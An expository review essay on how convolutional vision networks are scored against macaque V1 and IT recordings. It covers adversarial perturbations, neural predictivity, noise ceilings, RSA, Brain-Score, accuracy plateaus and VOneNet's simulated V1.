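# Primate visual cortex models as a test of humanlike visual representation in networks

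## Visual cortex, artificial networks and the difference between image and object

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers judge how closely an artificial vision network resembles primate vision by comparing it with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They consider a network humanlike when its internal activity predicts how a monkey's neurons respond to the same pictures. The most important areas for this comparison are primary visual cortex (V1) and inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 is the first stage of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond to local edges and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). IT lies several stages later, and its activity supports object recognition. Researchers use macaques because they can record from the animals' individual neurons and because macaque eyesight is close to that of humans.

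### The ventral stream

V1 and IT are the two ends of the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the back of the brain along its lower side. Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus to V1, then V2, V4 and IT. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, a review by DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), reports that each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the retina. Connections also run backwards, from later areas to earlier ones, but DiCarlo and colleagues' working hypothesis is that the fastest kind of recognition depends largely on signals travelling forwards.

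A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light can change the neuron's firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, mapped these fields in V1 by lowering fine electrodes into the cortex of lightly anaesthetised monkeys and showing them spots, bars and edges. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, have separate "on" and "off" areas divided by parallel straight lines. Light on an "on" area excites the cell and light on an "off" area inhibits it, so a bar excites the cell strongly only if it has the right orientation and position. Complex cells lack these separate areas. They also respond to bars of a particular orientation, but wherever the bar falls in the field. Of 272 cells in macaques, 177 were complex and only 25 definitely simple, though Hubel and Wiesel thought their electrodes had missed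 many simple cells because these are small.

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how complex cells could arise from simple cells. If a complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions, it will respond to that orientation anywhere in their combined area. They said this hierarchy might be over-simplified, but it has long been influential because it suggests that a visual system could be built by repeatedly detecting patterns and discarding some information about their exact positions.

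By the time signals reach IT, receptive fields are large, averaging between 10 and 25 degrees of visual angle in the studies that DiCarlo and colleagues compare. (A fist at arm's length covers roughly 10 degrees.) Most IT neurons respond to many different images, not just to one kind of object. They differ from earlier neurons in how well they tolerate changes in an object's position and size. A neuron that fires more for a chair than for a face tends to keep firing more for the chair when the two move or change size, even though its firing rates change.

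Two kinds of evidence tie IT to object recognition. The first comes from interfering with IT. Damaging or temporarily inactivating it can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart, whereas damage near the start of the stream causes blindness in part of the visual field. Some lesion studies found only mild deficits and at least one found none, perhaps because some of the tasks had easier solutions. Electrical stimulation of IT neurons also biases what monkeys report about complex objects. The second kind of evidence comes from decoding, in which researchers compare a weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons with a threshold. This identifies objects accurately across moderate changes of position, size and background, and it works better on IT than on earlier areas. Decoding alone would show only that the information is present in a convenient form, so the reason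 to think that the animal uses it comes from the lesion and stimulation experiments.

### Convolutional networks

The artificial networks were derived from this picture of the cortex. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces them to the Neocognitron, a model that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980 with "S-cells" and "C-cells" named after simple and complex cells. A modern convolutional network consists of layers of units. Each unit is a number that the network computes from other numbers, which in the first layer are the pixel values of an image.

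The main operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Take a filter with the three weights −1, 0 and 1, and a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. The four possible positions of the filter give 0, 1, 1 and 0. These values form a feature map, which records where the pattern (here a dark-to-bright edge) occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero. Pooling follows, and usually keeps only the largest value in each small stretch of the map. Pooling over all four positions gives 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the map becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, and pooling still gives 1. The unit before pooling behaves somewhat like a simple cell, and the pooled unit somewhat like a complex cell.

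A network has many filters in each layer and repeats these steps several times, so units in later layers depend on larger regions of the image and on more complicated patterns. The last layer has one unit for each category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest value.

A network learns most of its weights from labelled photographs, starting from arbitrary values. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each answer is, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss. The photographs usually come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, and that programs in the annual competition built on it had to sort pictures from Flickr and search engines into 1,000 categories. Each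 picture had one correct label. In 2012 an eight-layer convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, beat all earlier methods by a wide margin, and researchers have since commonly used networks with "standard ImageNet training" in comparisons with the brain.

The loss depends only on the label, so a network can lower it by relying on any texture or background that reliably accompanies a category in the photographs, even if that feature has little to do with the object. Lindsay cites experiments in which convolutional networks relied too much on texture and too little on shape when classifying images.

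### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a more disturbing sign that networks use unexpected features. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They got AlexNet to classify a varied set of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

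Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, a small image change that, unlike random noise, is computed to alter a network's output as much as possible. The term also covers changes computed to alter a neuron's response. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for the network, left none correctly classified. Other networks with different designs or training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

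Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear behavior of networks. In a single unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels, raising every pixel with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. With 150,000 pixel values, these invisible changes can add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

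Researchers mostly use two measures of the size of such attacks. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Two attacks can have similar L2 norms but very different L-infinity norms. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values from 0 to 1, which gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every colour value in a standard 224 by 224 pixel network input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, gives an L2 norm of about 1.52 but an L-infinity norm of only about 0.004.

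An attack is called white-box when the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can therefore calculate the gradient of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change to each pixel. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step for an L-infinity limit in essentially this form:

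x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack moves each pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then keeps every pixel value within a fixed limit of the original, such as 4/255. The attack repeats both operations many times, often from several random starting points.

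PGD cannot prove that a network is safe, because a worse perturbation may exist that it failed to find. Mądry and colleagues tested how likely that is by restarting PGD 100,000 times around individual images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, and the team conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. That is good evidence for the small-image networks they tested, provided that the gradients are informative.

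The same paper gives the standard account of adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images instead of clean ones. Training becomes a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary learning, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce that damage. This improves adversarial robustness, the accuracy that remains under perturbations up to a stated size. In 2017 the method gave 89 percent accuracy under strong attack on handwritten digits but only 46 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) note in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* that the method takes a lot of computation,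 tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and tends to protect best against the kind of perturbation used in training. The title of a mathematical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), suggests that the underlying weakness remains.

### Proximal features and distal properties

Ordinary vision faces a different problem with the relation between image and object, and it arises without any attacker. Suppose that a sheet of white paper reflects 0.8 of the light falling on it and a sheet of grey paper reflects 0.2. The white sheet lies in shade, where 100 units of light fall on it. The grey sheet lies in the sun and receives 400. The light that each sends to the eye, its luminance, is its reflectance multiplied by its illumination:

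white paper in shade: 0.8 × 100 = 80

grey paper in sun: 0.2 × 400 = 80

The eye receives 80 units from both. Luminance is a proximal feature, a property of the light reaching the eye or of the image. Reflectance, like size and shape, is a distal feature, a property of the object in the scene. No calculation can recover the reflectance from the number 80 alone, because countless pairs of illumination and reflectance values have that product. A visual system needs other information as well, such as the luminance of neighbouring surfaces or regularities in how light usually falls.

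In the sun, the white paper's luminance rises from 80 to 320, yet it still looks white to a human observer. This is perceptual constancy, the capacity to keep responding to one distal property while the proximal features it causes vary. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, gives parallel cases for size and shape. Two telephone poles, one 1 metre away and the other 100 metres away, look the same size, although the nearer one takes up far more of the retina. A tilted penny looks round, although it projects an ellipse.

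Cohen also argues that the word "constancy" can be misleading. We notice the edge of a shadow on a uniformly coloured cup, so our response to the two sides cannot be the same in every respect. Cohen cites an experiment by Arend and Reeves in which people adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They made large changes when asked to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when asked to make the patch look "cut from the same piece of paper". Human vision evidently retains both kinds of information. So finding a proximal feature such as luminance in the activity of a neuron or a network does not show that distal properties are missing. The test is whether some part of the response tracks the distal property when it and the proximal feature vary separately.

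Most theorists think that human vision passes that test. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar assumes that visual experiences generally represent the colour, shape and size of things rather than the state of the incoming light, and he treats this as a fact that needs explaining. Philosophers disagree about whether constancy explains it.

### Why researchers turned to monkey recordings

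Adversarial failures raised the suspicion that networks represent the image rather than the object. An adversarial perturbation leaves the photographed object unchanged, and a human viewer still gives the same answer, but the network gives a different one. The network's answer must therefore depend on something in the image that the viewer's does not. Dapello and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that the perturbations generally have no visible relation to the category in question.

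I think the inference is sound as far as it goes, but it compares unequal tests.

The attacker computed the perturbation from the network's own gradients. Nobody can do this for a monkey or a person, because their neural wiring is largely unknown. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that neuroscientists had to try perturbations in random directions, which are unlikely to include the worst one. Primate vision was considered the "gold standard" of robustness without having faced a comparable attack.

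Robustness and constancy are separate properties. A network could withstand every perturbation up to 4/255 and still treat white paper in shade and grey paper in sun as the same shade of grey.

Classification scores cannot resolve these doubts, since two systems can reach the same label using different features. The general resemblance between a convolutional network and the ventral stream cannot resolve them either, because engineers built it in. Lindsay argues that a network should be credited as a model of the visual system only for matching it in ways that nobody built in. Monkey recordings allow such a check at each stage. Experimenters can show the same images to the animal and the network and measure neural predictivity, which is how well the network's activity, after a fitted mapping, predicts the neurons' responses to new images. Dapello and colleagues extended the comparison with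 VOneNets, whose first block is a fixed simulation of V1.

Does a closer match to V1 or IT make a network resistant to the small image changes that primates appear to ignore? Does such a match show that the network represents objects in the world, or only that it represents some of the same image features as the brain?

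## How a network is scored against recordings from V1 and IT

Researchers usually summarize how well a network matches V1 or IT with one number between 0 and 1, called its neural predictivity for that area. They compute it in much the same way for both areas. The score depends on which images they show, how they fit the network to the neurons and how they account for noise, but rankings of networks rarely include these details.

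### From pictures to predictions

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe the standard test for IT. Monkeys keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while pictures appear for 100 milliseconds each. Electrodes in IT record spikes, and the researchers average each electrode's response over the period from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, and then over repeated showings of the same picture. This leaves a table with 2,560 rows, one for each image, and 168 columns, one for each recording site. (A site often picks up several neighbouring neurons at once, though the literature tends to call it a neuron anyway.)

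The network then processes the same pictures, and the researchers record the value of every unit in a layer. A network receives pixels and has no visual field measured in degrees, so they also have to decide how many degrees the picture covers. This matters most for V1, where receptive fields are small. Researchers commonly treat the input as 8 degrees wide.

No layer of an ordinary network corresponds to V1 or IT by design, so researchers usually try many layers and keep the one that best predicts the recordings. This inflates the score if they choose and test the layer on the same data. On the V1 test, they can avoid this by using 135 images to choose the layer and another 315 to score it. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used the same recordings for both purposes, but they checked their scores against private data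 and found almost perfect agreement. In a few networks, the designers assign layers to brain areas in advance. CORnet-S, which Kubilius and colleagues built, has four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT.

The next step is a regression. For each site, it looks for weights that turn the units' values x into a predicted response ŷ to image i:

ŷᵢ = b + w₁x₁ᵢ + w₂x₂ᵢ + w₃x₃ᵢ + …

A layer can have more than 100,000 units, while only about 2,300 images are available for fitting. With so many weights, ordinary regression could reproduce every response in the fitting set, noise included, and then fail on new images. Researchers therefore restrict the weights. Ridge regression minimises

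Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where y is the recorded response. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Partial least squares (PLS) instead condenses the units into a few weighted sums, chosen because they vary closely with the neuron's response, and fits the response to those. Kubilius and colleagues used 25 such sums. They had already reduced each layer to the 1,000 dimensions along which its activity varied most.

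They fitted the weights on 90 percent of the images, predicted the responses to the remaining 10 percent, and repeated this ten times so that every image was held out once. The Pearson correlation then measures how well predictions and recordings agree across the held-out images:

r = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √[ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − m)² ]

Here ȳ is the mean recorded response and m is the mean prediction. An r of 1 means the responses and predictions rise and fall in exact proportion, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relation. The score for the area is the median r over all sites, so up to half of the sites may have an r far below the score.

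The layer and its fitted weights together form an encoding model. The score applies to this combination, not to the network alone.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron's firing varies even when the same picture appears again, so a model that captured the neuron's average response exactly would still not predict the recorded response exactly. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out that such a model can look poor when recordings are noisy, and that researchers have not agreed on the best correction. The usual approach is to divide the model's score by a noise ceiling.

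To estimate the ceiling, researchers split the showings of each picture into two random halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across pictures. Call this correlation h. Each half contains only half of the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability R of the full average:

R = 2h / (1 + h)

R is the expected correlation between the full average and a second average based on the same number of new showings. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so its expected correlation with the recorded average is higher, at √R. If h is 0.47, R is 0.64 and the ceiling, √R, is 0.80. Some researchers use R itself as the ceiling, which gives higher corrected scores because R is lower than √R.

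Suppose that a network's predictions have a raw correlation of 0.55 with the recordings and that the ceiling is 0.80. There are two ways to report the result:

corrected correlation: 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69

share of explainable variance: (0.55 / 0.80)² = 0.47

Squaring the ratio of a network's raw score to the ceiling can turn a score above two thirds into one below half, even though the fit is the same. Brain-Score, the public platform researchers most often use to compare networks with the brain, squares this ratio. In the example in its installation guide, the raw score is 0.2255 and the ceiling is 0.8158. Their ratio is 0.2764, which is squared to give a final score of 0.0764.

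Ceilings also vary widely between recordings. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports a median reliability of 0.428 for 166 neurons in macaque V1. A perfect model of the median neuron would reach a correlation of only about 0.65, so a raw correlation of 0.5 would be good for these neurons but mediocre in cleaner data.

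A score of 1 would mean that a network predicts a neuron's responses as well as the noise allows. Even another monkey's brain might not predict them that well, since individuals differ. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) therefore proposes that a model should pass if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. If one monkey's IT neurons predicted another's with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.75, a network that also reached 0.75 would pass.

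### The recordings

The most widely used V1 test uses recordings from 102 neurons, which Freeman and colleagues recorded one at a time for a 2013 study that also covered V2. The monkeys saw 450 images of natural-looking texture or noise, each shown 20 times for 100 milliseconds. None of the images shows an object, so a network could score well without being able to recognise anything.

The IT pictures do contain objects. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* describes the full set as 3,200 greyscale images, made by pasting 64 objects from eight categories onto natural scenes at various positions, angles and sizes. The recordings come from two macaques. Pasting has the advantage that the background gives no clue to the object, whereas in ordinary photographs a boat nearly always appears with water. The drawbacks are that the pictures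 look artificial and show only 64 objects.

Papale, Wang and colleagues introduced much larger recordings, again from two macaques, in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax of the ventral stream*. The photographs come from a collection called THINGS. The main set has 22,248 of them, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and the recordings cover V1, V4 and IT with the same photographs. According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data via selective temporal integration*, which uses these recordings, the monkeys saw each photograph only once, for 200 milliseconds, apart from 100 test photographs that they saw 30 times each. Responses to single showings are noisy, but there are enough of them to fit the weights well, and the repeated photographs provide a clean test and a ceiling for the score.

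In all of these experiments the monkeys only had to look, which may have made the networks score higher than they otherwise would. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues report in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* that networks match IT less well when the animals have a task to perform.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole populations of neurons and needs no fitted weights, whereas regression predicts each neuron's responses separately. For each pair of images, the researcher correlates the two response patterns across all the neurons and subtracts the result from 1 to get a dissimilarity. The researcher does the same for the units of a network layer and then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities.

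Suppose that the dissimilarity between IT's responses to pictures of a dog, a cat and a car is 0.3 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car. If a network gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 for the same pairs, the rank correlation between the two lists is a perfect 1, because both put the pairs in the same order. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of neurons or units, and it doesn't require matching units to neurons.

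Regression and RSA can disagree sharply about the same layer. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, 10 might carry the information found in IT neurons while 990 respond to the background. Regression can give the 990 tiny weights and predict the neurons well. RSA counts all 1,000 equally, so differences in background dominate the dissimilarities and the score is low. A high regression score therefore shows that weighted sums of the layer's units can extract the information, while a high RSA score also shows that the information is about as prominent in the layer as in the recorded neurons. However, a few hundred electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT, and if they happen to sit among neurons of one type, a network with the right mixture for IT as a whole will get a lower RSA score. Some researchers compromise by reweighting the features before computing the dissimilarities.

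### Object recognition and Brain-Score

Yamins and colleagues made this kind of comparison central to the field in 2014. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), Yamins's team found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as IT neurons do. A network trained only to classify objects even predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the demands of object recognition had shaped the visual cortex, and that making networks better at recognition would also make them better models of the brain.

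Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) combined tests of neurons and behaviour into a single ranking, *Brain-Score*, and applied it to dozens of networks. Networks that did better on ImageNet generally did better on Brain-Score too. But the relation weakened once networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, counting only their first guess, and some small networks had higher Brain-Scores than many of the best classifiers. CORnet-S, one of the three highest-scoring networks on Brain-Score, had an ImageNet accuracy of 73.1 percent and far fewer layers than competing networks.

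In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) defend a combined ranking. They treat a network as a hypothesis about the brain's mechanisms that experiments can refute. A model that has to satisfy many experiments at once is harder to tailor to any one of them. The platform has since grown to dozens of datasets, and it now covers language as well as vision, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page.

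Averaging so many tests can hide large differences between a network's individual scores. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 networks with complete results on 69 measures and found that the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Scores for behaviour varied more than scores for neurons, so they largely determined the overall ranking. The top two networks overall ranked only 71st and 75th at predicting neural responses. A claim that a network is the "most brainlike" should therefore specify the brain area and the measure.

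### Accuracy above 70 percent

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were worse at predicting neurons in three sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score. The pictures in those sets were greyscale, and many were artificial, so newer networks might have done worse only because the pictures looked unlike their training photographs. To rule this out, the team used recordings made with high-resolution colour photographs.

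Two monkeys had electrodes in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while a photograph appeared in different positions, on a 16 by 16 grid for one animal and a 7 by 7 grid for the other. This exposed the neurons to each part of the picture in turn, so the researchers could map which parts drove them. The researchers tested 135 networks: 62 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, 25 vision transformers (networks that relate patches of an image to each other instead of sliding filters across it), and others trained on more data, without labels, or to resist noise and adversarial perturbations. They fitted the networks to the recordings by PLS and divided the correlations by the ceiling without squaring, so their scores are not on Brain-Score's scale.

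The downward trend appeared again in both monkeys. The best units of a highly accurate network responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, things that usually accompany faces, and other objects. Training without labels or against adversarial perturbations did not help.

Information from people did help. In an online game, participants had marked the parts of pictures that matter for recognising the object. The team trained six networks on ImageNet with an additional loss that rewarded sensitivity to the same parts. These "harmonized" networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. Their designs were ordinary, so the main fault probably lies in what networks learn from labelled photographs and not in how engineers arrange the layers.

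The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and prediction has weak points. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and thousands of positions within 14 photographs are a much narrower sample than thousands of photographs. The paper highlights two networks, with accuracies of 74.3 and 84.9 percent, that predicted IT equally well, which is a plateau rather than a decline. It also draws a frontier through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and prediction. Such a frontier slopes downwards by definition, so it is not separate evidence of a trade-off.

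The 2025 paper by Linsley, Feng and Serre covers more networks, taken from a public library that holds a decade of designs in a standard format. About 30 percent of them (111) classified pictures as accurately as people, and four did better. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted Brain-Score's IT data better, up to an accuracy of about 70 percent, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that accuracy, prediction got worse. EVA-02, a superhuman classifier from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. More training data went with a better match among the less accurate networks, but the team found no feature of size, design or training that explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

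Gokce and Schrimpf come to a milder conclusion. They object that earlier studies relied on ready-made networks that differ in many ways at once, or looked at IT alone. They therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions and tested them on V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. The following curves describe their results, with C standing for the computation spent on training in units of 10¹³ operations:

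neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The first formula gives a score of 0.39 at 10¹⁸ operations, 0.42 at 10¹⁹ and 0.44 at 10²⁰. The score never passes 0.48, however large the network and its training set become. Over the same range, the behavioural score rises from 0.30 to 0.39 and then 0.47, and it has no limit below 1.

One group finds a decline and the other a plateau. Gokce and Schrimpf's result is more reliable as an account of what scale does by itself, because they controlled the training. But it does not settle whether the most accurate published networks have got worse at predicting IT. Their main experiments used ImageNet and a similar collection called EcoSet, while networks like EVA-02 owe their accuracy to other data and methods as well. Both groups agree that above about 70 percent, a network's accuracy at naming objects no longer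 indicates how well it will predict IT.

### Why very different networks score alike

The plateau is also puzzling because convolutional networks and transformers, old and new, end up with similar scores. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, the families differed when training data were scarce and converged as data increased. Some untrained convolutional networks, with arbitrary weights, already had high neural scores. If networks that work differently fit the brain equally well, a good fit cannot show which of them works like the brain.

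Networks can get similar scores partly because of fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) used RSA to compared networks with brain scans of people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They first adjusted the weights of each network's features to match human IT, then tested the result on new pictures and new people. All the networks did well. Testing on new data was a good precaution against overfitting, but it did not separate the networks, because the fitting let each of them emphasise whichever of its features resembled those in IT.

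Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often such fitting leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each fitted network in turn to generate artificial judgements, with as much randomness as people show, and refitted all 20 networks to these. The network that generated the judgements should predict them best, but even with millions of judgements it did so less than 80 percent of the time. This is well above the 5 percent expected from guessing, but the errors were systematic, with some networks tending to give the best predictions for data that others had generated.

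That figure does not carry over directly to neurons, because Avitan and Golan studied judgements and their fitting adjusted many more weights than a regression for a single neuron does. They note that in an earlier simulation with noiseless network activity, regression could identify most networks, but not all. Real recordings are noisy and much smaller than their dataset, which makes mistakes more likely. A gap of one or two hundredths between two networks on Brain-Score is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is more like the brain.

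Regression may also favour networks whose activity varies along more dimensions, regardless of which features they represent. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* reports that such networks tend to predict cortex better. This could be because visual cortex also uses many dimensions, or because a layer with more dimensions gives the regression more predictors to combine. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

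The test images can also make two networks hard to tell apart. Only images for which the networks make different predictions can distinguish them, and in ordinary photographs many features occur together. A unit that responds to fur and a unit that responds to animals will predict much the same firing unless the monkey sees fur without an animal, such as a fur coat. Testing on held-out images does not solve this problem, because they come from the same collection as the images used for fitting. Prokop (2026), in *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex*, found a case of this in V1, where networks trained to predict responses to natural images reproduced only some of the results of classical experiments. The problem becomes more serious when experimenters use a network to design images that should drive a neuron.

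Networks may also score alike because they have learned some of the same things. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, computed how similarly each of 162 networks represented the photographs in every pair drawn from the 22,248 THINGS photographs. They split each network's similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which ranks the photographs by some property, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Some hardly reappeared at all, while the most widely shared scored 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

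Networks with more shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. Within a network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions also predicted IT better than the other half. How much a network shared with the rest was almost unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04) or its size. This fits the plateau, because if IT scores depend mainly on features that most networks acquire, further gains in accuracy will come from features that IT lacks. The results also mean that the resemblance is partly real and not just a product of flexible fitting. The study doesn't establish why networks acquire these features in particular, and whether the features concern objects or only images is a separate question.

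A small network can predict neural responses. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) first built a 60-million-parameter model of macaque V4 by alternating between recording from neurons and retraining the model. A 2023 preprint of the work by Cowley and colleagues reports that its predictions were about 50 percent more accurate than those of the usual networks trained on visual tasks. The team then compressed it into models with roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and lost almost no accuracy. Strong compression also worked for V1 and IT. For V1, Du reports in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* that models with two convolutional layers explain about 70 percent of the variance.

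These small models show that most of a large classifier is unnecessary for predicting a given neuron. The ventral stream as a whole may still be complex, because the models predict individual neurons and were not built to recognise a thousand categories. The 50 percent improvement in V4 shows that, at least in that area, the neurons' responses contain a good deal of predictable structure that networks trained on visual tasks miss, so the plateau there is not a limit set by noise.

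Older models also do well in comparisons with human brains. Diaz (2025) used RSA on brain scans and found that AlexNet matched or beat top networks from Brain-Score in every region tested. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, compared modern networks with HMAX on scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs. HMAX is a hand-built model that Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999, and it follows Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells. The modern networks were better models of IT, but most were no better than HMAX as models of V1, and some were worse. HMAX came first under RSA and tied for first when the researchers paired single units with single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures.

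A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so HMAX might lose its advantage if the models were scored against recordings from individual cells in macaques. Its success is still a reason for caution about what a V1 score can establish, because HMAX does not rely on training on ImageNet. The networks it was compared with included some that Dapello and colleagues had designed specifically to model V1.

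## How a simulated V1 is built into a network

A VOneNet joins a hand-built model of V1, in the tradition of HMAX, to a network trained for recognition. Dapello and colleagues designed it after finding that networks that predicted V1 better also tended to withstand small adversarial perturbations better. They replaced the first block of an existing convolutional network with the VOneBlock, a simulation of V1 whose weights never change.

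The simulated V1 replaced the first part of AlexNet, CORnet-S and ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often use as a standard of comparison. In ResNet50, it replaced a single convolution and the usual steps that follow. In CORnet-S, it replaced everything the designers had assigned to V1.

The VOneBlock follows the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, a classical description of V1 neurons. In this model, a neuron's average response depends on a weighted sum of the light in its receptive field, passed through a simple nonlinear function. The number of spikes then varies randomly around that average.

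### Gabor filters

The weights for the sum come from a Gabor filter, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. Its value at a point (x, y) is

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp[ −½ (x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²) ] · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The cosine produces the stripes. Their orientation is θ, their spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle) is f, and the phase φ determines whether a light stripe, a dark stripe or an edge lies at the centre. The exponential makes the stripes fade, over a distance σ₁ across them and σ₂ along them. These two sizes depend on the frequency:

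σ₁ = n₁/f and σ₂ = n₂/f

n₁ and n₂ measure the size of the receptive field in cycles of its stripes. For example, if f = 2 cycles per degree and n₁ = 0.5, then σ₁ is 0.25 degrees.

An ordinary network learns its first filters from photographs. Dapello and colleagues instead drew each filter's values at random from distributions measured in macaque V1. The orientations and frequencies follow two 1982 studies by De Valois and colleagues, and the sizes follow Ringach's 2002 measurements. Only the phase is drawn from a uniform distribution.

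The distributions matter as well as the ranges, because some combinations of values are rare in V1. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared a block that followed the measured distributions with one that drew each value uniformly from the same range. The uniform block had many filters with both a high frequency and a large n₁, and therefore several cycles. These filters contributed a disproportionate share of the block's output to the next layer. In the biological block, most of that output came from filters with middle to high frequencies and a medium n₁.

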